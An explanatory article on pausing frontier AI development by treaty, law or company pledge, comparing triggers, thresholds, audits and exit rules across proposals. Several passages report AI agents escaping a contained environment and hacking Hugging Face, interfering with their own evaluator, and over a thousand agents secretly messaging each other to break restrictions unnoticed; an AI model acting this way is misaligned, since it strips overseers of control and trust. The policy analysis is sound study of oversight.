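# Pausing AI development by treaty or by company pledge

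## What a triggered pause is and what holds anyone to it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A pause is a temporary stop to a specified part of that work, with a rule for ending it. In a triggered pause, governments or companies agree beforehand on a condition, called the trigger, and anyone the agreement covers must stop when the condition is met.

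Two related ideas are halting and pacing. A halt is a stop with no set end that lasts until somebody judges development safe. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities while development continues. Writers sometimes use "halt" and "pause" interchangeably. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses both words for the stop it proposes.

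Calls for a pause go back to at least 2023. They became urgent in 2026 because AI models were doing much of the work of building AI models. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. By September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The end point of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models in a repeating cycle. "We are not there yet", Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, but the company thought it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day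 (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Policymakers were more divided (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

### How a frontier model is made, and where a pause could cut in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first gather and clean the data. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model until it has learned a broad range of patterns. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has wide abilities but is not tuned for any particular job.

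In post-training, developers tune the model by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and they test it between rounds. This takes less computing power than pretraining and a lot of human labour. Developers then build a system around the model, with filters, tools and an interface, and deploy it externally, to customers or the public, or internally, to the company's own staff. They keep updating the system for as long as it is in use.

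Pretraining is the easiest stage to imagine stopping, since it is long, costly and tied to very large data centres. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. But a company that stops pretraining can still improve the models it has already pretrained. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they work on a question.

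A ban on release keeps a new model from the public but lets the company's own researchers go on using it, including to build the next one. A pause meant to prevent recursive self-improvement therefore has to cover internal use, the stage outsiders know least about.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a frontier company that can use its computing power to serve customers, make models more capable, or do safety research. One kind of pause sends all the computing power to customers, and an inspector need only confirm that no chips are training or improving models. Another kind stops capability research and gives the freed chips to safety work. This is harder to inspect, because the inspector must check that the "safety" computing really is doing safety research.

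Gan also separates the danger of running a model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause on development removes only the second danger, and only while the pause lasts. Models already running remain as dangerous as they were unless the pause also covers their use or safety research makes them safer during it.

### Five questions about any pause

Designs for a pause vary a great deal in length and ambition, but five questions are enough to describe and compare them:

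1. What triggers the pause?
2. Who decides that the trigger condition holds?
3. What must stop?
4. What ends the pause?
5. What happens to a party that does not comply?

Anthropic's six-week delay applied to the pretraining of one model and was to last until at least a date in January. The company had judged that training its next generation of models required better security and better alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) than it then had. Nobody outside the company had the power to penalise it for starting early. Strictly, this was a pause without an advance trigger, because Anthropic adopted the higher standard and the delay in the same recent decision.

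Many written promises to pause omit necessary details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, criticizes one that promises "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" for not specifying precisely what would make a pause necessary or how the company would carry one out.

### The kinds of trigger

A compute threshold is a trigger set by the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as carrying systemic risk, which brings extra legal duties but not a pause. Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found figures ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some proposals combine several thresholds. Tolga Bilge's draft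 would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban anyone from developing models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, and because large collections of chips are hard to hide. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The *International Agreement* draft cites a trend in which the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two years, so a fixed threshold would stop covering models as capable as those it once covered.

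A capability threshold ties the pause to an evaluation, meaning a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The researcher Luca Righetti has suggested, as a hypothetical, a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Volunteers would work with or without the model's help, and a rule might require a pause if the group with the model did markedly better. Scholefield and colleagues report that Righetti wants tests of this kind because the results of ordinary ones are hard to interpret. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers biology questions well may still be no help to a would-be attacker. A capability threshold can trigger a pause only after training has begun, because there must be a model to test.

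A risk threshold goes further because it is based on how likely and how severe the harm would be with safeguards in place. The same model could exceed the threshold at a company with poor security but not at one with good security. Gan takes up an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which no company may run more than a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors. By Gan's arithmetic, a constant risk of 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year.

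A developer might show that it is below such a threshold by submitting a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under one kind of rule, development continues until somebody shows that it is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty proposals, would instead require the developer to show that development is safe, as regulators of other high-risk industries do. When the evidence is thin, the two rules can lead to opposite decisions, even with the same evidence and the same threshold.

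Finally, a trigger can be an incident, something that has already gone wrong. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule for such cases might require a company whose agents attack outside computers without instruction to stop work on the models involved until investigators have reported. An incident trigger needs no forecast, but it works only if people hear about the incident, which is one reason Scholefield and colleagues want companies to have a duty to report harm.

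### Who decides, and what ends the stop

A trigger has no effect until someone declares that its condition has been met. The company's executives, a private auditor, or a council set up by treaty could make that decision. So could an AI security institute (called an AI safety institute in some countries), a government body that tests advanced models. Developers know their models best, but they also have the most to lose from an unwelcome result. Scholefield and colleagues would give the decision to an international network of AI security institutes and leave governments to ensure that development stops.

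Ending a pause also takes a decision, often a harder one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, calls simply stopping all further progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that green-lighting is harder to organise between countries, because judging whether a new model is safe may mean sharing the secrets of how it works.

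*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists the main candidates for an exit rule: a fixed date with a vote on renewal, the judgement of an expert council, or the consent of all the parties. It also distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits by a step, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement permanently. A compute limit is easy to loosen in steps because the parties can raise the number. Older treaties offer little precedent for termination, since none of the arms control and environmental agreements Finke reviewed set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

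### Treaty, law, contract and company policy

The fifth question is what happens to a party that does not comply. The answer depends mostly on what sort of promise it made. The sentence "development must stop if the model can do X" has quite different force in a treaty, a statute, a contract and a document on a company's website.

A treaty binds the states that join it. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot join as states do, and a treaty on pausing AI would not normally give anyone a direct way to shut down their training runs. Each government would have to do that through its own law, for instance by passing a statute or by making a training licence conditional on obeying an order to stop. Scholefield and colleagues therefore give states the final responsibility for enforcing a pause. Enforcement can fail if a company defies its government or if a government declines to act against its own company.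 If a government breaches the treaty, Finke expects the usual remedies of international politics, such as sanctions, a referral to the United Nations Security Council, or a loss of reputation. States can also leave treaties, under rules that vary from one treaty to another.

Some international agreements are less strict. A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad obligations first and leaves the details to later protocols, as the United Nations climate convention did. Soft law, such as declarations and voluntary codes, sets expectations without creating a legal duty to meet them.

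A national law needs no consent from the companies it covers. A regulator can investigate, a court can impose a penalty, and a company that dislikes the rule has to obey it while lobbying to change it. But a legislature cannot simply order a laboratory in another country to stop. It can control access to its own market, as the EU's AI Act does by banning the sale in the EU of systems that break its rules.

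Companies could also bind each other by contract. Martin describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance that its rivals will not take advantage. A contract is one way to supply that assurance, because the others could go to court if one side broke it. But a contract does not bind companies that never signed it, and the parties can agree to drop it. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are also generally suspect under competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging" without government support.

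That leaves a company's own policy. Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most of this activity remains voluntary. The company writes the policy, interprets it, decides whether its conditions hold, and can rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, contained the best-known company promise to pause, and Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. A company that breaks its promise may still face a backlash from customers, staff or the press. A few governments have begun to turn parts of these policies into legal requirements, but without such a law, outsiders can enforce little.

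*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) also separates principles for legislation that would cover frontier companies generally from the steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. The six-week delay is one of the voluntary steps, and it places no obligation on OpenAI, Google or xAI.

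## A treaty that pauses development when agreed warning signs appear

The leading frontier companies work under different governments, mainly those of the United States and China, so a pause that covers them all needs both governments to agree. But they disagree about surveillance, censorship, military uses of AI and how fast the technology should advance, and neither trusts the other. Supporters of a triggered pause think a treaty can leave those disagreements unresolved.

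*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two governments need to agree only on preventing catastrophe. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, writes that neither government gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself, speed up work on its successors, evade oversight or enable a biological or cyber disaster. She proposes that they negotiate when to slow or stop development, which she considers more realistic than a permanent limit on its pace. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments launched at the United Nations in 2025, likewise describe a short list of prohibitions as the minimum that rival states can agree on.

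A government that promises to stop if a certain danger appears gives up little when it signs. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed a treaty of this kind in Time in November 2024. It argued that all existing AI was far below the dangerous level and could continue as before, and that future systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling, could also go ahead.

Disagreement about the danger may even make such a treaty easier to agree on. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, compared the debate about existential risk to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. A government that shares his view expects never to have to pause, so it expects signing to cost little, while a government that is afraid gets an assurance that its rival will pause too. If a pause would cost a country $100 billion and its advisers put the chance of ever reaching the trigger at one in ten,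 the expected cost of signing is $10 billion. That figure rises towards $100 billion as the trigger becomes more likely.

Some evidence suggests that China's leaders share the fear. In July 2026, as DW reported, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. It also gives a reason to doubt that he meant what safety researchers mean by loss of control. The day before, an essay in the party's main theory journal had leaned towards a wider idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power. The two governments could therefore agree to the same wording with different dangers in mind, unless the treaty described the danger precisely enough to test for it.

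Negotiators who waited for the danger to become obvious would have little time to work out a treaty. A Lawfare article warns that leaders who do nothing now may later have to act under intense pressure, without the infrastructure or trust they need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and calls for limits now instead of a trigger, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

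### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues turned the Observatory's idea into treaty provisions. Under their treaty, a model trained with more than a set amount of compute would be audited, and a pause would follow only if the audits went badly. By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any training run above a critical compute threshold.

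National AI security institutes carry out most of the treaty's tasks. They choose and revise the compute threshold and decide how to count the compute. They also examine models during development, at intervals they approve, and judge whether the risk is acceptable. In Time, the Observatory argued that they should have this role because they know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private laboratories.

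Developers above the threshold face three kinds of audit. One of these, an audit of the model, combines evaluations with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. An ordinary user has "black-box" access and sees only what goes in and what comes out. Auditors with full "white-box" access can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training), follow its internal activity, and train it further to find out what it could become capable of. Scholefield and colleagues want public bodies to run some of the evaluations with at least partial white-box access.

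A security audit checks whether outsiders could steal the weights, the source code or the training data. A thief with the weights could remove the safety filters, so a model that behaves well under its developer's control may still be dangerous. A governance audit covers the company's risk assessments, emergency procedures and staff attitudes. The nuclear industry provides the precedent: inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency read documents and interview employees on site. Accredited private firms could do both kinds of audit, which are less likely to require sensitive information and which other industries have long practised.

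The treaty would ideally cover companies and governments, and civilian and military models. Scholefield and colleagues think it must include both the United States and China to be effective. Unlike several earlier drafts, theirs makes no exception for an international research institute.

The 2025 version of the proposal would trigger a pause in more situations than the 2024 version, but each pause would stop less. In the 2024 version, coming too close to loss of control would lead each country to halt "any potentially unsafe training" within its borders. In the 2025 version, any unacceptable risk, including malicious use and ordinary malfunction, would trigger a pause, but only in the development of the model in question.

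### Where earlier drafts set the threshold

Scholefield and colleagues don't give a figure for their compute threshold, but they review the figures in other proposals. Some of these set a single level at which regulation begins, while others add higher levels with stricter rules.

| Proposal | Regulation begins | Joint laboratory only | Nobody may develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, draft treaty | 10²¹ FLOP | – | – |
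| Miotti and Wasil, *Taking Control* | – | 10²⁴ FLOP | – |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ FLOP | – | – |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Cass-Beggs and others | – | Above "tolerable" risk | Above "unacceptable" risk |

The highest figure for starting regulation is ten thousand times the lowest, a gap that better algorithms could cover in a little over eight years. At the threefold yearly improvement cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a developer could by then do with 10²¹ FLOP what takes 10²⁵ today.

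Most domestic rules have set higher thresholds. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have used the same threshold. A lower threshold covers more harmless models, but algorithms would have to improve more before a dangerous model could be trained with too little compute to reach it.

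Regular revision reduces the problem. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Two other researchers, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, think a review might be necessary every couple of months. On the threefold trend, an unrevised threshold would be about 20 percent too high after two months and three times too high after a year. Finke points out that even a well-maintained limit on compute would not stop progress, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models below it.

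PauseAI, a campaign group, also bases its threshold on the number of parameters in a model and on whether developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023. The group concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the second measure may be hard to enforce.

Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose limits that don't use numbers. A model whose risk is more than tolerable may be developed only in an international joint laboratory. If the risk is unacceptable, nobody may develop the model until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Better algorithms do not make these limits obsolete, but two officials could read the same test results and disagree about whether the risk is tolerable. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which surveyed experts, started from the observation that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate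 and how to set them.

### One model, from first audit to pause order

Suppose the institutes have set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American company plans a model called Heron that will use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁴ for post-training. The treaty applies if both stages count, because the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not if only pretraining counts. Researchers disagree about which method is right, and Scholefield and colleagues leave the choice to the institutes. If the institutes count both, the cloud provider that rents the company its chips reports the usage to a government authority, and oversight begins.

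An accredited firm first audits the company's security and finds that a determined intruder could copy Heron's weights. The audit is compulsory, but the provisions set no consequence for failing it. The institute might count the poor security towards Heron's risk or just tell the company to fix it.

The American institute examines Heron halfway through pretraining and finds nothing alarming. The company may have continued training during the examination, since the provisions do not specify whether a developer must wait for the result.

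At the next audit, after post-training, the institute runs a trial of the kind Luca Righetti has suggested. Forty volunteers with no background in biology attempt a harmless stand-in for one step in making a weapon, half of them with Heron's help. Nine of the twenty with Heron succeed, compared with three of the twenty without it. If Heron made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, so the institute suspects that Heron is dangerous but is not sure.

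Under the treaty, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states must ensure a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. The American institute cannot conclude either, so Heron should not go ahead, but nobody is required to stop it.

The institute also asks for a safety case, as it is allowed to. The company argues that its filters will block dangerous questions. The institute declares the risk unacceptable because a thief could remove the filters, and the security audit has shown that theft is feasible.

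It is unclear whether that declaration is enough. Scholefield and colleagues give an international network of institutes the authority to pause, but they set out no voting rule and no way to appeal. The American institute may also be the only one with white-box access to Heron, because governments are wary of letting foreign officials examine their companies' most sensitive models. The other institutes would then have to accept its findings. They would likewise have to rely on Chinese testers for a Chinese model, and when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, only five institutions sharing the work of one.

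If the network agrees, the United States must make sure that Heron's development stops. The provisions do not settle whether the company's engineers may keep using Heron to help build its next model, or whether a rival with a similar model must stop as well. They set no condition for resuming work and no penalty if the United States lets the company carry on. Scholefield and colleagues suggest trade and a share in AI's benefits as incentives for compliance, but the pause provision includes neither.

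Some of these gaps are normal in a short proposal, and diplomats could fill them. The missing definition of unacceptable risk is more serious because the whole treaty depends on it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* objected that the plan left the crucial details to the institutes. The proposal's side replied that it was only the outline of a solution and that others would have to fill in much of it, "including the crucial question of when to pause".

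### Who has to prove what

Heron's second audit would have been easy to resolve if the treaty had said who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. He would therefore start with the evidence that would persuade them and the public, and work backwards to a practical test. This approach suits people who worry about stopping a useful technology on weak evidence. It has two weaknesses: development continues while the evidence accumulates, and the regulator can only test for dangers it has thought of.

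Miotti and Wasil put the burden of proof on the developer, who would ideally explain how the system reaches its conclusions. They accept that nobody can do this at present and suggest that broader risk assessments may have to serve instead. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, also put the burden on developers in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024). The statement mentions rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to meet that burden.

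How hard this would be depends on the standard. In Time, the Observatory suggested that a developer of more general AI should show that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002 percent a year, or one in 50,000. To show that with 95 percent confidence from experience alone, a developer would need about 150,000 years of independent operation without a loss of control. Nuclear engineers reach comparable figures by combining the failure rates of parts they can test separately, but nobody can yet divide an AI model into such parts.

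The Observatory described its figure as the one society accepts for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper by Scholefield and colleagues cites the American nuclear regulator's looser goal of a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year, but a developer could not demonstrate that level of safety for a frontier model either. If states strictly enforced either figure with today's methods, they would in effect halt all development above the threshold, which the conditional treaty was meant to avoid. If the regulator instead had to prove that a model was dangerous, most models would go ahead, because tests are seldom conclusive.

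One approach is to increase the burden of proof on developers as models become more capable. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which scientists signed in Venice that September, proposes early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model may be close to doing something forbidden. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing. Above it, the developer must make a high-confidence safety case, and states could require independent experts to approve it "prior to further training or deployment". This approach seems the most workable because developers of weak models do not have to meet an impossible standard of proof, and nobody has to wait for conclusive evidence that a strong model is dangerous. For some dangers, a safety case may be fairly simple at first, because the developer can show that the model lacks the ability to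 cause the harm. The case becomes much harder to make once the model has that ability.

### Red lines as triggers

The early-warning thresholds are there to protect red lines, which the scientists had drawn in Beijing six months earlier. IDAIS listed five:

- No AI system should be able to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people have expressly approved the step and helped with it.
- None should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence.
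- None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four.

These lines are too vague as written to trigger a pause. A company whose models do most of the work of building their successors could claim it had not crossed the first line as long as a human approved each step. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, whether they had crossed the fourth line depended on what counts as "serious". Nobody had to settle the question, because the statement's signatories were scientists rather than states.

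Together, the Beijing and Venice statements amount to a fairly complete design. When a model crosses an early-warning threshold, its further training or deployment stops until independent experts approve its safety case. Countries that do not meet the common standards could lose access to global markets. The main gap is that neither statement gives a number or a test for any of the thresholds, and the signatories call for more work on both.

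Later meetings took a similar approach. IDAIS reports that participants in Shanghai in July 2025 called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* also notes that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned about losing control through recursive self-improvement. The 2026 meeting in London focused on misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories warned that groups with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Rival governments may find it easier to agree on that danger because it comes from third parties and threatens them all.

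The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has much broader support, with more than 300 prominent signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. But the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red lines and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them in talks. It is therefore not yet settled who would declare a breach, what would have to stop, or for how long.

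Many of its examples would also be poor triggers for a pause. The organisers mention giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches and using them for mass surveillance or to produce child sexual abuse material. If someone broke one of those rules, a government would want to stop that use and punish the people responsible, but it would have no obvious reason to halt the training of frontier models. The same goes for some ideas in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), such as a rule against AI that encourages self-harm. Another of the Call's examples, an uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, comes closer to a reason for pausing development.

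Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere can work out together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before deployment. Placing the red lines would remain a political choice, even with more science.

### Wagman's warning signs

A threshold applied to one model at a time can miss a general change in how companies build AI. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, proposed at the time of the 2024 Seoul summit that an international network should test continuously for early-warning indicators. Wagman offers a list of what such indicators might be:

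- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do on their own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in computing use that point to aggressive scaling
- development practices that leave people much less able to see what autonomous systems are doing

A pause would begin when the agreed indicators showed a dangerous capability approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up. "Specified development steps" would then slow or stop before anyone reached the capability. Wagman (2026) had already argued in May that waiting until after a catastrophe to govern AI amounts to surrender.

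Such a treaty is attractive because it would pause development early. But the trigger compares two speeds, and negotiators would have to agree on how to measure both. The first indicator is the easiest to express as a number. A treaty might use a figure like Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research and development, though Anthropic produces that figure and would have an interest in keeping it low if a high one meant stopping. It is hard to think of a similar number for the strength of safeguards.

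Some of the signs are also visible already. Wagman herself describes OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident as trying to interfere with the system evaluating them. This weakens the argument that agreeing early is easier because the trigger seems unlikely to be reached. In the earlier example, signing had an expected cost of $10 billion because the country's advisers saw only a one in ten chance of reaching the trigger. If they put the chance at eight in ten, the expected cost rises to $80 billion. Earlier triggers protect better, but it is harder to get governments to accept them.

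Wagman thinks independent evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei has proposed, could supply part of the evidence for deciding when to pause. These evaluators would not show the US government what China was doing in secret, or show China what the US was doing. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that compliance makes sense. Her experience is with the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering that publicly lists countries with weak controls, which makes banks more wary of dealing with them. Since the trigger depends on safeguards falling behind, a pause would naturally end once they had caught up.

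### A one-month pause and a convention

All the designs so far require the parties to agree in advance on what to do when a warning sign appears. A note from the research group Forethought, presented as closer to work in progress than the group's usual publications, proposes deciding most of that later. The note concerns an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

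A panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion had begun. AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators would guide the panel without binding it. The threshold should come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over and before one country has far more power than all the rest. It should also come late enough for politicians to see that the explosion may be near, and for AI to help them deliberate.

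The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month if the panel found that the agreed warning signs had appeared. It would use the month to host an international convention to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, protecting democracy once armies and police forces are automated, and possible rights for digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused development and did not try to steal model weights, but the United States would probably still have the final say.

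The pause would end after a month unless the convention extended it. A country that kept developing AI during the pause would lose its seat at the convention. Forethought suggests that machine learning researchers in the United States could form a union and agree to keep working after the threshold only if the government kept its promise.

The main argument for the plan is that it gives politicians a date on which they have to act, even though the change itself is gradual. By then they would also know more than they do now. The United States could pause for a month without losing its lead, provided the lead is longer than that. Forethought admits that the plan might fail if the lead is shorter.

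The convention might also meet too late if capabilities grew explosively within days or weeks. Forethought considers such rapid growth very unlikely, and would start the pause as soon as the panel declares the threshold crossed. Forethought calls regulating now the most compelling alternative, but argues that a planned convention would encourage early work, much as people draft most of a new country's constitution well before the constitutional convention meets.

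A reader of Forethought's note commented that governments might spend years waiting for an explosion that never came while the dangers from gradual progress built up. The panel might also declare an explosion too early because AI had passed some benchmark. Some countries might offer larger concessions because they expected never to have to make them. A government that signed for that reason would bear the full burden of a pause only when the trigger arrived, which is also when it would gain the most from breaking its promise.

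## A treaty that halts development now

A government can sign a triggered pause hoping that it will never have to stop development, but a treaty that halts development now requires it to stop at once. In the earlier example, signing a triggered pause had an expected cost of $10 billion. An immediate halt would cost the country $100 billion, or more if it lasted longer than the triggered pause would. Supporters of an immediate halt therefore have to explain why governments should pay at least ten times as much for protection from the same danger.

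### The case against waiting

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed draft treaty for an immediate halt. Their main reason for halting now is that nobody knows which training run will produce the dangerous model. They would prefer limits based on what a model can do, but developers cannot confidently predict a new model's abilities before they train it, so a test can find the danger only once the model exists.

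Scher and colleagues want to halt development now, while training is the main thing governments need to control. Once a dangerous model exists, it may be hard to contain. If it is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which takes more intrusive monitoring. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. A model that can do much of the work of AI research might also find better algorithms, which would let developers make up for a limit on their chips.

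A trigger also works only if someone notices that its condition has been met. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, September 2026) described a case in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out, and more capable agents could do much more in that time.

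Delay also makes cheating easier to hide, because every year there are more AI chips in more places. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that this might change as governments recognised what superintelligence would mean for geopolitics.

According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and governments already take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. One survey they cite found that 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These figures support drastic action, but not necessarily now, because a later pause might remove most of the same risk. The case for stopping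 now therefore depends on how much warning anyone can expect. If tests reliably gave a year's notice, waiting would look much better.

Some people made the same argument in 2023. Models have since improved enormously without a catastrophe, so a halt then would have come earlier than necessary, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

### The 2023 forerunner

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty written with Akash Wasil. Its main provision would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for armies as well as companies. Developers working between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to follow safety rules, such as outside audits and risk estimates. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in most or all domains), however little compute they need.

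Each state would also have to hold regular emergency drills to test whether it could stop a training run in progress or cut off access to a model already in use. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it, so it could begin without the United States or China. An international agency, which the parties would still have to negotiate, could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

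The 2023 ban covers developing, possessing and using any system above its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement, GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. So OpenAI would have had to withdraw a product that millions of people were using. MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, has the same ceiling but lets people keep the models they already have.

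### What anyone could still train

Scher and colleagues divide new training runs into three bands. The comparisons below use their estimates for particular models and for the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Training compute | Rule for a new model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | 16 H100s reach 10²² in about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval beforehand, then monitoring | 16 H100s need about two years to reach 10²⁴ |
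| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3: 3 × 10²⁴; DeepSeek-R1: about 4 × 10²⁴; gpt-oss-120B: about 5 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was near the state of the art in August 2025 and used three times as much compute as the treaty would allow. Heron, the imaginary model whose audits caused problems under the conditional treaty, would use twelve times the limit, and this treaty would prohibit it even if its developer presented a safety case.

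By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The treaty would allow people to keep running these models but prohibit using more than 10²³ FLOP to post-train any of them. Many have published weights, so a ban on using them would be impossible to enforce. Large modifications are easier to detect because they require a large cluster of chips.

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, so their treaty's limit is also a guess. They deliberately set it low to allow for better algorithms, and because they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

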